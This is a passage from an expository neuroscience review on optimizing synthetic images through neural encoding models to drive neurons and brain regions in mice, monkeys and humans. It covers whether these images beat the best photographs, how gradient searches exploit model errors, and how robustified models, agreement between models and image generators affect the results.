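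The comparison with cropped photographs is more relevant to superstimuli. The optimized images drew significantly stronger responses than the photographs from about a third of the 150 neurons, all in one mouse. Contrast alone can't explain this, because the images were matched for contrast. Eleven neurons responded significantly more strongly to the photograph. Chance would produce about four such cases, so some of these differences are probably real.

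Even the 52 wins don't quite establish that the images were superstimuli relative to the 5,000 photographs, because the model selected the photograph used for comparison. If the model ranked the photographs wrongly, the mouse may never have seen the one that would have excited the neuron most. Ponce and colleagues avoided this problem with the monkey neuron Ri-10 by testing it on all 2,550 natural images. Doing the same for 150 neurons, each needing its own cropped version of all 5,000 photographs, would take 750,000 images even without repeats. A practical compromise would be to show the model's top 20 or 50 photographs for each neuron.

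### Different images for the same neuron

Ding and colleagues used the loop to study invariance, meaning the ways in which an image can change while a neuron continues to respond strongly. For each neuron they searched for 20 images that differed as much as possible but all had a predicted response of at least 85 per cent of the predicted maximum. The search minimized

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{\hat f(x_i)}{\hat f(\hat x)},\, 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j),$$

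where $\hat x$ is the neuron's single best optimized image and $d$ is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response falls below the 85 per cent threshold. The second rewards the search for pushing the two most similar images apart. Ding and colleagues tried many values of $\lambda$ and kept the largest one that left all 20 images above the threshold.

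This design tests the model more strictly than checking whether an optimized image beats a control, because the model predicts a specific number. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the measured responses to the varied images averaged 75 per cent of the measured response to $\hat x$, with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points. Ding and colleagues call this close to the predicted 85 per cent, and the varied images clearly did excite their neurons. But the measured loss was 25 per cent rather than the predicted 15, a statistically significant difference.

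In a second experiment, they showed ten of the images 20 times each to test each one individually. Only 18 per cent of 1,490 images produced a response significantly below the 85 per cent threshold. This figure understates the shortfall, because 20 noisy measurements are often too few to distinguish 70 per cent from 85. From a power analysis, the researchers estimated that the typical response to a single varied image was between 64 and 73 per cent of the response to $\hat x$.

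We would expect optimization to cause a shortfall in this direction. The search looked for images as far apart as possible whose predicted responses still passed a threshold, and an image passes more easily if the model overestimates its response than if it underestimates it. Ordinary errors in the model could therefore produce a systematic loss. Some errors wouldn't affect the ratio, however. If the model overestimated the responses to $\hat x$ and to the varied images by the same proportion, the measured ratio would still be 85 per cent.

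A neuron might also respond to the varied images just because they resemble $\hat x$. To check this, Ding and colleagues made two sets of control images that were closer to $\hat x$, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. One set consisted of random alterations of $\hat x$, and the other of natural image patches that resembled it. In 318 neurons, the random alterations drew 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and the natural patches drew 63 per cent. So the model had correctly predicted which changes a neuron tolerates.

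Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the image, while the other part could contain any piece of a particular texture. The researchers tested this description by building new images from it. These produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31 per cent for images made from texture alone.

Ding and colleagues also fitted a network to three other mice's responses to movies, trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions for still photographs, and optimized images against the second. The measured responses to the varied images averaged 80 per cent of the response to the best image, so adding the second network did no obvious damage.

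They also searched 41 million crops of photographs for natural images with equally high predicted responses. Only 0.006 per cent of the crops reached 85 per cent of the predicted maximum, but 37 per cent of the neurons had more than 20 crops that did. For these neurons, the best photographs in a very large collection come fairly close to the optimized image in predicted response. An optimized image that beats the best of 5,000 photographs might have a smaller advantage, or none, over the best of 41 million crops.

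### Monkey V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo had tested the same approach in monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). According to Shinkle and Lescroart, the team optimized images against an encoding model built on one layer of a neural network, and the images drove measured responses in V4. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) adds that the method could control the firing of recording sites as a group and, to some extent, independently.

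A later reanalysis of the recordings suggests that this success didn't depend on accurate predictions for every site, and that a model can find images that excite a site but still rank them poorly. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, fitted new models to the responses of three monkeys to pictures of objects on random photographic backgrounds. When the models used features from ResNet-50, a widely used network, their predictions for held-out pictures of this kind correlated with the measured responses above 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites. For the optimized images, which showed abstract patterns without recognizable objects, the correlation was above 0.6 at only 38 per cent of sites and below 0.4 at 40 per cent.

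Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, found no such drop. They recorded single neurons, fitted weights on top of a frozen network and tested the optimized images on the same day. Across 55 neurons in one monkey, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.61 both for ordinary photographs and for the optimized images and their controls. But in each session they had selected the six neurons that the model predicted best, and the average correlation across all their V4 neurons was 0.43. They also used a robustified model, which may have helped.

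For each neuron, Willeke and colleagues chose as controls the seven photographs out of 5,000 with the highest predicted responses, and matched their size, position and contrast to the optimized image. The optimized images drew stronger measured responses on average across the neurons, but this doesn't show that every optimized image drew a stronger response than all seven photographs.

In experiments of this kind, predicted and measured responses rise and fall together fairly well for selected neurons, but the predicted level can be wrong. Willeke and colleagues report that some of their predictions missed the actual firing rate, probably because the firing of those neurons had drifted since the first recording. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review, overstates the evidence when it says that measured responses match the predicted firing rates.

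### Steering a response and exceeding its natural maximum

An optimized image can steer a response, or move it in the intended direction. It can also exceed the natural maximum, the strongest response to any photograph in the comparison, which makes it a superstimulus relative to those photographs. Exceeding the maximum is much harder than steering. Suppose a brain region's average response to photographs is 0 on some scale, and the best photograph in a large collection draws a 3. An optimized image that draws a 2 has steered the response a long way, but the best photograph still draws a stronger one.

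A study that compares optimized images only with average ones can't distinguish these outcomes. The distinction matters especially in human fMRI, because an ordinary photograph of a face already excites the FFA strongly, so its response is hard to exceed.

#### Six people and 480 images

Gu and colleagues tested FFA1 (a subdivision of the fusiform face area), the extrastriate body area, and VWFA1 (a subdivision of the visual word form area). For each region, they fitted an encoding model to each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and averaged the eight models' predictions to make a group model. They then scanned six new people, which tested whether the predictions carried over to people whose data had not been used to build the model.

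For each region, they assembled four sets of 40 images:

- the photographs with the highest predicted responses, out of 72,000
- photographs with predicted responses close to average
- synthetic images optimized for the highest predicted response
- synthetic images optimized for an average predicted response.

The synthetic images came from BigGAN-deep, a generator that takes a category, such as a breed of dog, and a list of random numbers. The program first generated 100 images from each of 1,000 categories to find the categories with the highest predicted responses. It then used gradient steps to adjust the random numbers.

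In all three target regions, the images with the highest predicted responses drew significantly stronger measured responses than those with average predicted responses, for both photographs and synthetic images. The synthetic images did not draw stronger responses than the best photographs in any of the three. Gu and colleagues also measured neighbouring regions with similar preferences and found significant differences in four of them.

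| Region measured | Region the images were meant for | Stronger measured response |
|---|---|---|
| FFA1 | FFA1 | no significant difference |
| Extrastriate body area | extrastriate body area | no significant difference |
| VWFA1 | VWFA1 | photographs |
| Anterior temporal face area | FFA1 | synthetic images |
| Fusiform body area 1 | extrastriate body area | synthetic images |
| Medial temporal face area | FFA1 | photographs |
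| VWFA2 | VWFA1 | photographs |

The loss in the word areas may be due to the generator, which produced objects that normally carry writing, such as speedometers and bottles, but not legible text.

Synthetic images beat photographs in the anterior temporal face area and the fusiform body area, but this is weak evidence that they exceeded the strongest response a photograph could produce there. The researchers had chosen the competing photographs because they were predicted to excite two other regions, FFA1 and the extrastriate body area. In the two regions where synthetic images won, these photographs didn't draw significantly stronger responses than average ones. The advantage in the anterior temporal face area appeared again in a second scan, so it is probably real, but Gu and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the extra attention people pay to unfamiliar-looking faces.

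These comparisons also use averages of 40 images. A single synthetic image might have produced a stronger response than every photograph, even in FFA1, but finding it would require enough repeated measurements to distinguish a strong response from noise.

#### Did better models produce larger effects?

Gu and colleagues found that steering worked better in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. Across the six people, the model's accuracy correlated positively with the size of the effect, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between the average responses to two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation within the sets).

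However, they calculated the accuracy from the same scan, using the images that they had selected for high and average predictions. The two measures are then partly the same thing. In the simplest case, with two equally large sets of images and one predicted value for each, the correlation between predicted and measured responses is exactly

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}.$$

From $d$ alone, a person with $d = 1$ would have a correlation of 0.45, and a person with $d = 2$ would have a correlation of 0.71. The real data included images meant for other regions, so the overlap was incomplete. It is still plausible that better models steer responses better, but a convincing test would measure accuracy on a separate set of photographs.

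#### Images made for one person

For the second scan, Gu and colleagues built a personal model for each participant. It predicts the response of FFA1 as a weighted sum of the predictions for the eight people in the original dataset,

$$\hat f_{\text{personal}}(x) = b + \sum_{s=1}^{8} w_s \hat f_s(x).$$

Only nine numbers had to be fitted to the new person, and 384 images from the first scan were enough. Each participant then saw images optimized for their own model, for the other participants' models and for the group model.

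In FFA1, the region these images were meant to excite, personal synthetic images drew practically the same measured response as group images. They drew a slightly larger response than images made for other people, but the difference wasn't significant. In three other face regions, people responded significantly more to their own synthetic images than to those made for others, so the personal models evidently captured some real differences between people. Choosing photographs with the personal model instead of the group model didn't significantly increase the response in any face region.

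#### Images that target one region over another

Shinkle and Lescroart compared optimized images only with one another. They made images for five regions: V3, an early visual area; the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects; the FFA; the extrastriate body area; and the retrosplenial complex, which responds to scenes. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person, but only in the FFA for the other.

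They then optimized images against the average prediction for four people and showed them to four others. Again, four of the five regions responded most to the images optimized for them, and this time the effect was significant in V3, the FFA and the extrastriate body area. So the images also worked on people they weren't optimized for, as Gu and colleagues had found with theirs.

Neither test included photographs, so the results show that the images steered activity towards particular regions, but not how they compare with a good photograph of a face or a body. The search wasn't designed to produce the strongest possible response either. Shinkle and Lescroart put the model weights for the five regions on a common scale and subtracted their average from those of the target region. The search therefore maximized

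$$s(x) = \hat f_{\text{target}}(x) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} \hat f_r(x),$$

where $\hat f_r$ is the rescaled predicted response of region $r$. Suppose one image has a predicted response of 5 in the FFA and an average of 4 across the five regions, while another has 3 in the FFA and an average of 1. The search prefers the second image, with a score of 2 against 1, although its predicted response in the FFA is lower. This is a sensible objective for finding out what distinguishes one region from another. It also means that a photograph could draw a stronger response from the FFA than the optimized image even if every prediction were correct.

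## Predicted gains that may not exist in the brain

When an optimization program picks the image with the highest predicted response, part of that image's predicted advantage over other images is usually error. How much depends on how the program searches. When it chooses among photographs, a modest share of the predicted gain is false, but when it uses a gradient search, almost all of the gain can be false.

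### Choosing the best of 10,000 photographs

Suppose the true responses to photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts the true response plus an error, $\hat f = f + e$. The errors are also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and are independent of the responses and of each other. The predictions then have variance 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118.

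The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.85 on average, so the highest prediction will be about $1.118 \times 3.85 \approx 4.3$. The expected true response to an image with a given prediction is

$$E[f \mid \hat f] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25}\,\hat f = 0.8\,\hat f,$$

which comes to about 3.4 for the winning photograph. The model has overestimated it by 0.9, although its errors average zero over all the photographs.

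| Photographs searched | Highest prediction | Expected true response to that photograph | Best true response available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

This kind of error is fairly harmless. Only about three of the 10,000 photographs would have a true response above 3.4, so the chosen image is still excellent. Searching more photographs never backfires, because it raises the true response as well as the prediction. An experimenter who knows the error variance can also correct the prediction by multiplying it by 0.8.

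A less accurate model overestimates the response by more. If the error variance were 1, the squared correlation between predictions and true responses would be 0.5, close to what good fMRI models achieve on photographs. The highest prediction would then be about 5.4, but the expected true response to that image would be only 2.7.

### Why a gradient search can do worse

In the example above, each photograph's prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with an average true response would need an error of more than eight standard deviations to reach a prediction of 4.3, which practically never happens. A gradient search isn't limited to errors that occur by chance, because it can construct an image on which the error is enormous.

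Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern of strength $a$, so that $f = a$, but the fitted model is $\hat f = a + 3b$, where $b$ is the strength of some fine texture. If $b$ never exceeds 0.01 in photographs, the model's error on them is at most 0.03, and it looks nearly perfect on the held-out test. But the search can raise $b$ from 0 to 2, which increases the predicted response by 6 without changing the measured response.

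The errors on neighbouring images are also related, so the program can accumulate error over many small steps. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the predicted response changes by about $\hat g \cdot \delta$, where $\hat g$ is the gradient of $\hat f$. A change of length $\varepsilon$ raises the prediction most when it points along $\hat g$, by about $\varepsilon \lVert \hat g \rVert$. A random change of the same length typically shifts it by about $\varepsilon \lVert \hat g \rVert / \sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step along the gradient typically changes the prediction about 388 times as much as a random step of the same length.

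The measured response also has a gradient, $g$, which no one can observe directly. The optimized change raises the measured response by about $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the model's gradient. If the two gradients point in unrelated directions, $\cos\theta$ is close to zero and nearly all of the predicted gain is missing from the measured response. Testing the model on photographs reveals little about this angle, because photographs hardly vary along many of the directions in which a program can change them.

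Even a shift from one kind of natural photograph to another makes encoding models much less accurate. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded responses to 8,233 photographs in seven monkeys, mostly in inferotemporal cortex. In one test they fitted models to the three-quarters of the photographs with the lowest contrast and predicted responses to the remaining quarter. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature, using features from eight pretrained networks. The models' accuracy on these tests (in squared correlation) was between 20 and 66 per cent of their accuracy on randomly held-out photographs.

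Some of this drop may come from the narrower range of the test photographs, which can lower a correlation even when the errors stay the same size. But Madan and colleagues also sorted photographs by their distance from the fitting data, as measured by a recognition network. Accuracy was lower for distant photographs than for ordinary held-out ones, and lowest for the most distant. An optimized image may be much further from the fitting data than any of these photographs.

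### Imperceptible changes that move the prediction

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested how easily a small change to a photograph can shift an encoding model's prediction. They used 14 standard pretrained networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with captions. They also used several versions of ResNet-50 that had been robustified through adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly looks for small changes that make the network fail and then adjusts the network's weights to resist them.

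The researchers fitted each model to fMRI responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used 485 photographs for fitting and 515 for testing, and kept only voxels with very strong selectivity in the FFA, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area. For each voxel and photograph they then estimated the model's sensitivity,

$$s = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \big| \hat f(x + \delta) - \hat f(x) \big|.$$

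They ran one search to raise the prediction and another to lower it, and kept the larger shift. This came to nearly two million attacks across all models, voxels and settings. Most analyses used $\varepsilon = 5$. If spread evenly over the image, a change of this size shifts each value by about 3 of the 255 steps between black and white, and a pilot test suggested that people couldn't see it.

The standard models predicted responses to the held-out photographs about equally well but differed widely in their sensitivity to small changes in an image. In one example, adding barely visible noise to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted FFA response far outside its usual range. The same noise had little or no effect when it was shuffled. The robustified models were much more stable and about as accurate, so an experimenter who compared only held-out scores would have no reason to prefer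 them.

McNeal and Ratan Murty next tested whether a change designed to shift one model's predictions also shifted those of the other models. They averaged each model's predictions for 50 reliable voxels in a region and took a single gradient step. Changes that strongly shifted one standard model's predictions usually had little effect on those of the other standard models or the robustified ones. Changes designed for a robustified model transferred somewhat better.

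A single step tests only a model's most sensitive direction, so the researchers also calculated how each of the 50 predictions changes with each value in the image. From this they extracted the 50 directions to which the predictions as a group were most sensitive. Standard models shared few of these directions. The most sensitive directions of two models were nearly at right angles, as two random directions in such a large space would be.

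The researchers didn't show the altered images to people in a scanner, so the results don't show how much a real FFA would respond to them. But many of the predictions must be wrong, because the models disagree with each other. Two models can both score very well on photographs, and if one then predicts that a change to an image will greatly alter a region's response while the other predicts almost no effect, at least one of them must be wrong.

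### A face image optimized through TRIBE v2

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses across the whole brain from video, sound and language. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people who watched films and short clips or listened to stories. When they gave it ordinary pictures from a localizer experiment, its predictions reproduced the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written words. So, at least for ordinary pictures, it makes sensible predictions about which regions respond most to each category.

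Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran a gradient search through the model for seven visual regions. Since TRIBE v2 expects video, they repeated each still image for 64 frames, which they describe as mildly off-distribution. For the FFA, their search maximized

$$\bar f_{\text{FFA}}(x) - \bar f_{\text{rest}}(x) - 0.001\,\lVert S \rVert^2,$$

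where the first two terms are the average predicted responses inside and outside the FFA, and $S$ holds the strengths of the waves that make up the image. The last term discourages strong fine texture. Each search took 3,000 steps, and the researchers ran five from different random starting points. All five produced eyes, noses or other parts of faces.

| Image | Predicted FFA response |
|---|---|
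| Optimized, colour | 0.343 |
| Optimized, greyscale | 0.339 |
| One photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| One drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Random noise, average of five | −0.020 |

The optimized greyscale image has about four times the predicted response of the photograph. This doesn't make it a superstimulus, even for the model, because the comparison uses only one photograph, and thousands of other faces might have scored higher. Bladon and Bent say they included the photograph and the drawing only to give a sense of scale. Running the model on a large collection of photographs would have given a proper comparison without a scanner.

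They also didn't measure brain responses, so a real FFA might respond more weakly to the optimized image than to the photograph. The predicted gain is open to doubt because when Gu and colleagues measured a subdivision of the FFA, their synthetic images did no better than the best photographs.

The colour image shows that a search can use extra freedom badly. Colour tripled the number of values the program could change, but the prediction rose by only 0.004. The face remained recognizable under pink and teal tints and a layer of fine texture, which Bladon and Bent interpret as adversarial. They consider the greyscale score a more faithful measure of how face-like the image is. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how the picture looks, and only measuring the FFA's response could establish whether it ignores the texture.

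Starting the search at low resolution also raised selectivity, the predicted FFA response divided by the average for the other regions. In a separate test, selectivity was 3.59 when the program started at full size and 13.33 when it started at 64 by 64 pixels and moved up to 128 and then 256. This is probably because the search settles on a coarse structure before it can add fine texture.

The jump in selectivity is hard to interpret, though, because the ratio becomes very large whenever the average for the other regions is near zero. In the paper's main results, the greyscale face image's predictions for the other six regions nearly cancel because some are positive and others negative, and the same formula gives a ratio of about 55. A higher ratio therefore doesn't imply a higher predicted response in the FFA. The researchers also found no clear benefit from gradually increasing the resolution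 for greyscale images.

The highest-scoring FFA image was not clearly the most face-like of the five. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing examples by eye instead of by score. That makes sense for illustrating what the model has learned, but it would be a poor way to choose an image for a brain-scanning experiment, because people tend to pick whatever already looks like a face.

The closest thing to a measured test of TRIBE v2 on artificial still images used charts. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, ran the model on two kinds of chart from a published fMRI experiment to predict which kind would produce the stronger response in each of 14 areas of the cortex. The predictions were correct for 11 areas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time if the areas were independent, which they probably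 aren't. The researchers couldn't test whether the predicted sizes of the differences were right, and no one had optimized the charts to exploit the model.

### How sensitive real neurons are

Measurements in a monkey suggest that McNeal and Ratan Murty weren't quite right to reason that a good model of the brain shouldn't react to changes people can't see. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how far small, targeted changes to a photograph could shift the firing of 21 recording sites in inferotemporal cortex.

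The researchers couldn't calculate a neuron's gradient, so they used a robustified network as a stand-in and improved it over six days. Each day they used the model to optimize small changes to photographs, showed the monkey the original and altered versions, and refitted the model to the responses. The new data therefore came from the kind of image on which an encoding model is most likely to fail. For the smallest changes, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

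The researchers divided each shift by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs so that they could compare neurons with units in artificial networks. The recording sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robustified networks. The real gap between the sites and the robustified units is probably larger, because the program could use the exact gradient for artificial units but had to rely on an imperfect model of the neurons, which must have missed some of the most effective changes.

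All the sites responded to changes far too small to alter what a person sees. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a fifth of the size that McNeal and Ratan Murty mostly used, people distinguished altered photographs from originals 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At $\varepsilon = 10$, Guo and colleagues altered photographs from each site's least preferred category and raised the average response to about 310 spikes per second, compared with an average of 216 for the most preferred category. They call the altered photographs superstimuli, but 216 is a category average, and the best single photograph in that category would have drawn a stronger response.

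A model should react somewhat to invisible changes in an image, but standard networks still seem far too sensitive to them. These results may not apply directly to fMRI, because a change that excites one small cluster of neurons may leave its neighbours unaffected or even reduce their activity, in which case the average over a voxel would barely move.

### Robustified models as a check

Adversarial training chooses a network's weights $w$ to minimize its worst error near each training image:

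$$\min_w \; \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(w;\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification error and $y_i$ the correct label. The network learns to ignore small patterns that would otherwise change its answer. An encoding model built on its features usually has smaller gradients, so a search has to make larger and more visible changes to raise the prediction.

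McNeal and Ratan Murty showed this by fixing the size of the predicted effect and letting the amount of change to the image vary. With standard models, a faint, meaningless pattern was enough to produce the effect. With robustified models, the program had to alter the picture's content, for example by making it more face-like to raise the predicted FFA response, or turning people into background to raise the predicted response of the place area. These changes also affected the predictions of other models, especially robustified ones.

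Part of that transfer may be due to the size of the changes, which were much larger than those made with standard models. The researchers compared them with random noise of equal size, which had less effect. A more informative test would enlarge the changes from a standard model to the same size and check whether they transfer too.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robustified ResNet-50 to make subtle changes to photographs and recorded the responses in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. They wanted to shift activity at about ten recording sites in a chosen pattern, such as raising activity at one site and leaving the others unchanged. The altered photographs shifted activity in the intended directions, and the model largely predicted which patterns would be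 easier to produce.

The model was much less accurate about the size of the effect. For a sample of patterns, it predicted shifts of roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses. The typical measured shift was 2.7 standard deviations, which is still large but well below the predictions.

Gaziv and colleagues tested one possible cause by replacing the monkey with a simulated one, whose "neurons" were units from the same network they had built the model on. The model's features were therefore exactly right, and only the weights connecting them to the simulated neurons could be wrong. Even when they fitted those weights using about as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. Small errors in the fitted weights can evidently cause a large overestimate once a search exploits them, even in a robustified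 model.

Robustness also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that predicts the same response to every image is perfectly robust but useless. Adversarial training protects a network only against small changes to images like those in its training set, whereas a search that starts from noise and runs for thousands of steps can end up much further from those images.

### Agreement between models as a check

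Another way to catch false gains is to optimize an image using one model, then predict the response with a second model built on a different network. If the second model predicts little or no increase, the gain probably comes from a quirk of the first. The second model can't be used in the search. If the program raises the average prediction of both models, it will favor images that produce falsely high predictions in both, and their agreement will no longer be independent evidence.

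This check makes sense only if the features that networks share are more likely to exist in the brain than the features on which they differ. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that shared features are. They divided the activity of many networks into more than 200,000 components and measured how well each could be predicted from other networks and from human fMRI. Most components were specific to one network and had little counterpart in the brain. Components that many networks shared also tended to resemble brain activity, and the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.61 and 0.68 in three groups of trained networks.

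Part of this relationship arises because shared components tend to account for most of a network's activity. After Chen and Bonner adjusted for this, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks with random weights also shared components, but these resembled the brain much less. So networks can agree simply because they process the same photographs in similar ways.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 vision models and found that those with more widely shared features predicted activity in monkey inferotemporal cortex more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74. Both this study and Chen and Bonner's used ordinary images, so neither tested whether agreement between models about an optimized image predicts a strong measured response, which an experimenter would need to know.

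One result suggests caution even for photographs. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) scored how consistently different networks represent each image, and how consistently different human brains in the Natural Scenes Dataset do. The two sets of scores had little correlation, so the images on which networks agree are not generally the ones on which brains agree.

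Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) provide a more direct warning in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They altered photographs of human faces until a group of 14 networks classified them as monkey faces, then showed them to monkeys and people. A tiny change was enough for the networks, but changes nearly 400 times as large, measured by mean squared difference between pixels, had essentially no effect on the monkeys' face-selective neurons or on people's judgements. All 14 networks were convolutional and had trained on the same photographs, so they probably shared many of the same weaknesses.

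Images optimized through a model fitted to the neurons worked better. At the largest change tested, a classifier applied to the neurons' firing patterns labelled 19 per cent of the altered human faces as monkey faces, and people labelled 64 per cent of the altered faces as monkeys. The failure of the 14 networks doesn't rule out agreement between encoding models as a useful check, because their agreement was on a label rather than a predicted neural response.

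However, encoding models can also share errors if researchers fit them to the same recordings, because the noise in those recordings will push their weights in similar directions. Fitting the second model to a separate half of the data would avoid this but would make both models less accurate. Yuan and colleagues also found that encoding models fitted to some categories of picture predicted responses to other categories poorly, even when the pictures were unaltered. The problem remained across eight networks and several fitting methods. Two models that were never fitted to a certain kind of image may therefore make the same wrong predictions about it.

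## How the image generator shapes the result

An experimenter who distrusts an encoding model can restrict the images the search can produce. A natural-image prior is any constraint that keeps the search near images resembling photographs, where the model's predictions should be more accurate. But the prior also changes what the final image looks like. If a search for images that excite the FFA produces a face, that may be because the region responds to faces, or because the generator turns almost any code into a recognizable creature.

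### Forms of natural-image prior

The weakest priors only discourage fine grain. A common one penalizes total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\max_x \;\; \hat f(x) - \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big).$$

In a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels has a total variation of 8,064. If the left half is black and the right half white, the total variation is only 64. A search that penalizes total variation will therefore add texture only if it raises the predicted response a lot. Blurring the gradient has a similar effect. These smoothness penalties don't favour objects, though, since a blank grey square incurs no penalty.

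A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is more restrictive. Its developers train an image generator together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from photographs. They adjust the generator until the discriminator makes many mistakes. A search over the generator's codes can find only pictures that the generator can produce. In BigGAN, which Gu and colleagues used in their fMRI experiments, half of the code's 256 numbers determine the object's category and the other half determine details such as its pose and size.

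Diffusion models are a newer kind of generator. Their developers add noise to photographs and train a network to estimate that noise. A photograph $x_0$ becomes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, at each step.

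The encoding model's gradient can guide this process. A half-finished picture is still noisy, and researchers would have to show noisy pictures to the animal to fit a model that handles them well. The program avoids this by first estimating the finished picture,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

and then changing the noise estimate to

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \gamma\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \hat f(\hat x_0).$$

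The program subtracts $\tilde\varepsilon$ from the picture instead of $\varepsilon_\theta$. Because the gradient was subtracted from the noise estimate, this adds the gradient to the picture. $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially this step, but applies the encoding model to a mixture of $\hat x_0$ and $x_t$. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues) rescales the gradient to a fixed length at every step.

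Guided diffusion roughly favours pictures with a high value of

$$\log p(x) + \gamma \hat f(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the generator is to produce $x$ without guidance. If one picture is a hundred times less likely than another, its predicted response must be higher by $\ln(100)/\gamma$, or about $4.6/\gamma$, to make up for it. Increasing $\gamma$ therefore weakens the prior. The KL penalty, which developers use when they train image generators on predicted human preference, strikes a similar balance.

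### One neuron, two generators

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce used the firing of a single recording site to steer two searches at once. One search used DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 experiments, which mostly produces textures without coherent objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. On a standard measure of distance from ImageNet photographs, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim 197 and white noise 416. But DeePSim is more flexible. It reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

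The researchers recorded from two monkeys in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first part of inferotemporal cortex that signals reach after V4. Images from the two searches appeared in random order, once each. Both searches used the CMA algorithm and scored images by the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds. They ran 170 paired sessions and kept 154 after excluding short or unstable ones.

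| Area | Sessions | Texture-like generator succeeded | Object-like generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 106 | 67 | 65 |

Success means that firing rose significantly above its level for the first images, at a significance threshold of 0.01. This measure puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images already drew more firing than DeePSim's in all three areas and left less room for improvement. At a threshold of 0.05, BigGAN's overall success rate rises from 55 to 68 per cent, with two successes in V1, while DeePSim's barely changes.

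The final responses don't have this problem, and they lead to much the same conclusion. DeePSim's final images drew significantly more firing than BigGAN's in V1 and V4, but the difference was not significant in posterior inferotemporal cortex. When both searches succeeded there, the average final response, as a share of the highest average that any round of images reached in the session, was 0.821 for DeePSim and 0.820 for BigGAN. In V4, the figures were 0.898 and 0.784.

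For V1 and V4, BigGAN's prior excluded some of the most exciting images, so an experimenter who used only BigGAN would have underestimated how strongly neurons there can fire. Wang and Ponce also checked whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak. In four monkeys, they altered the final image in small steps along 10 to 20 directions in the generator's code space. After successful searches, firing peaked within the range tested along 52 per cent of the directions that affected it, and rose or fell steadily along only 12 per cent. After unsuccessful searches, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. Successful searches tended to end near a peak among the images that BigGAN can produce, which may not be the peak among all images.

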